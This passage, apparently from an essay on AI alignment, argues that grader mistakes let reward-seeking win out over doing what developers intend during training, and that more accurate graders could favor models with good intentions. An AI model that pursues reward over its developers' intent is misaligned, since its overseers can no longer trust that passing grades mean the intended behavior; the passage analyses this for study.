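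Doing what the developers intend also works everywhere, as long as the graders reward it. Variety favors reward-seeking over good intentions only where a grader's mistakes make the two lead to different behavior. More accurate graders could therefore make training more likely to produce the second child, even if no grader would ever be accurate enough for satisfying it to be a finished AI's only aim.
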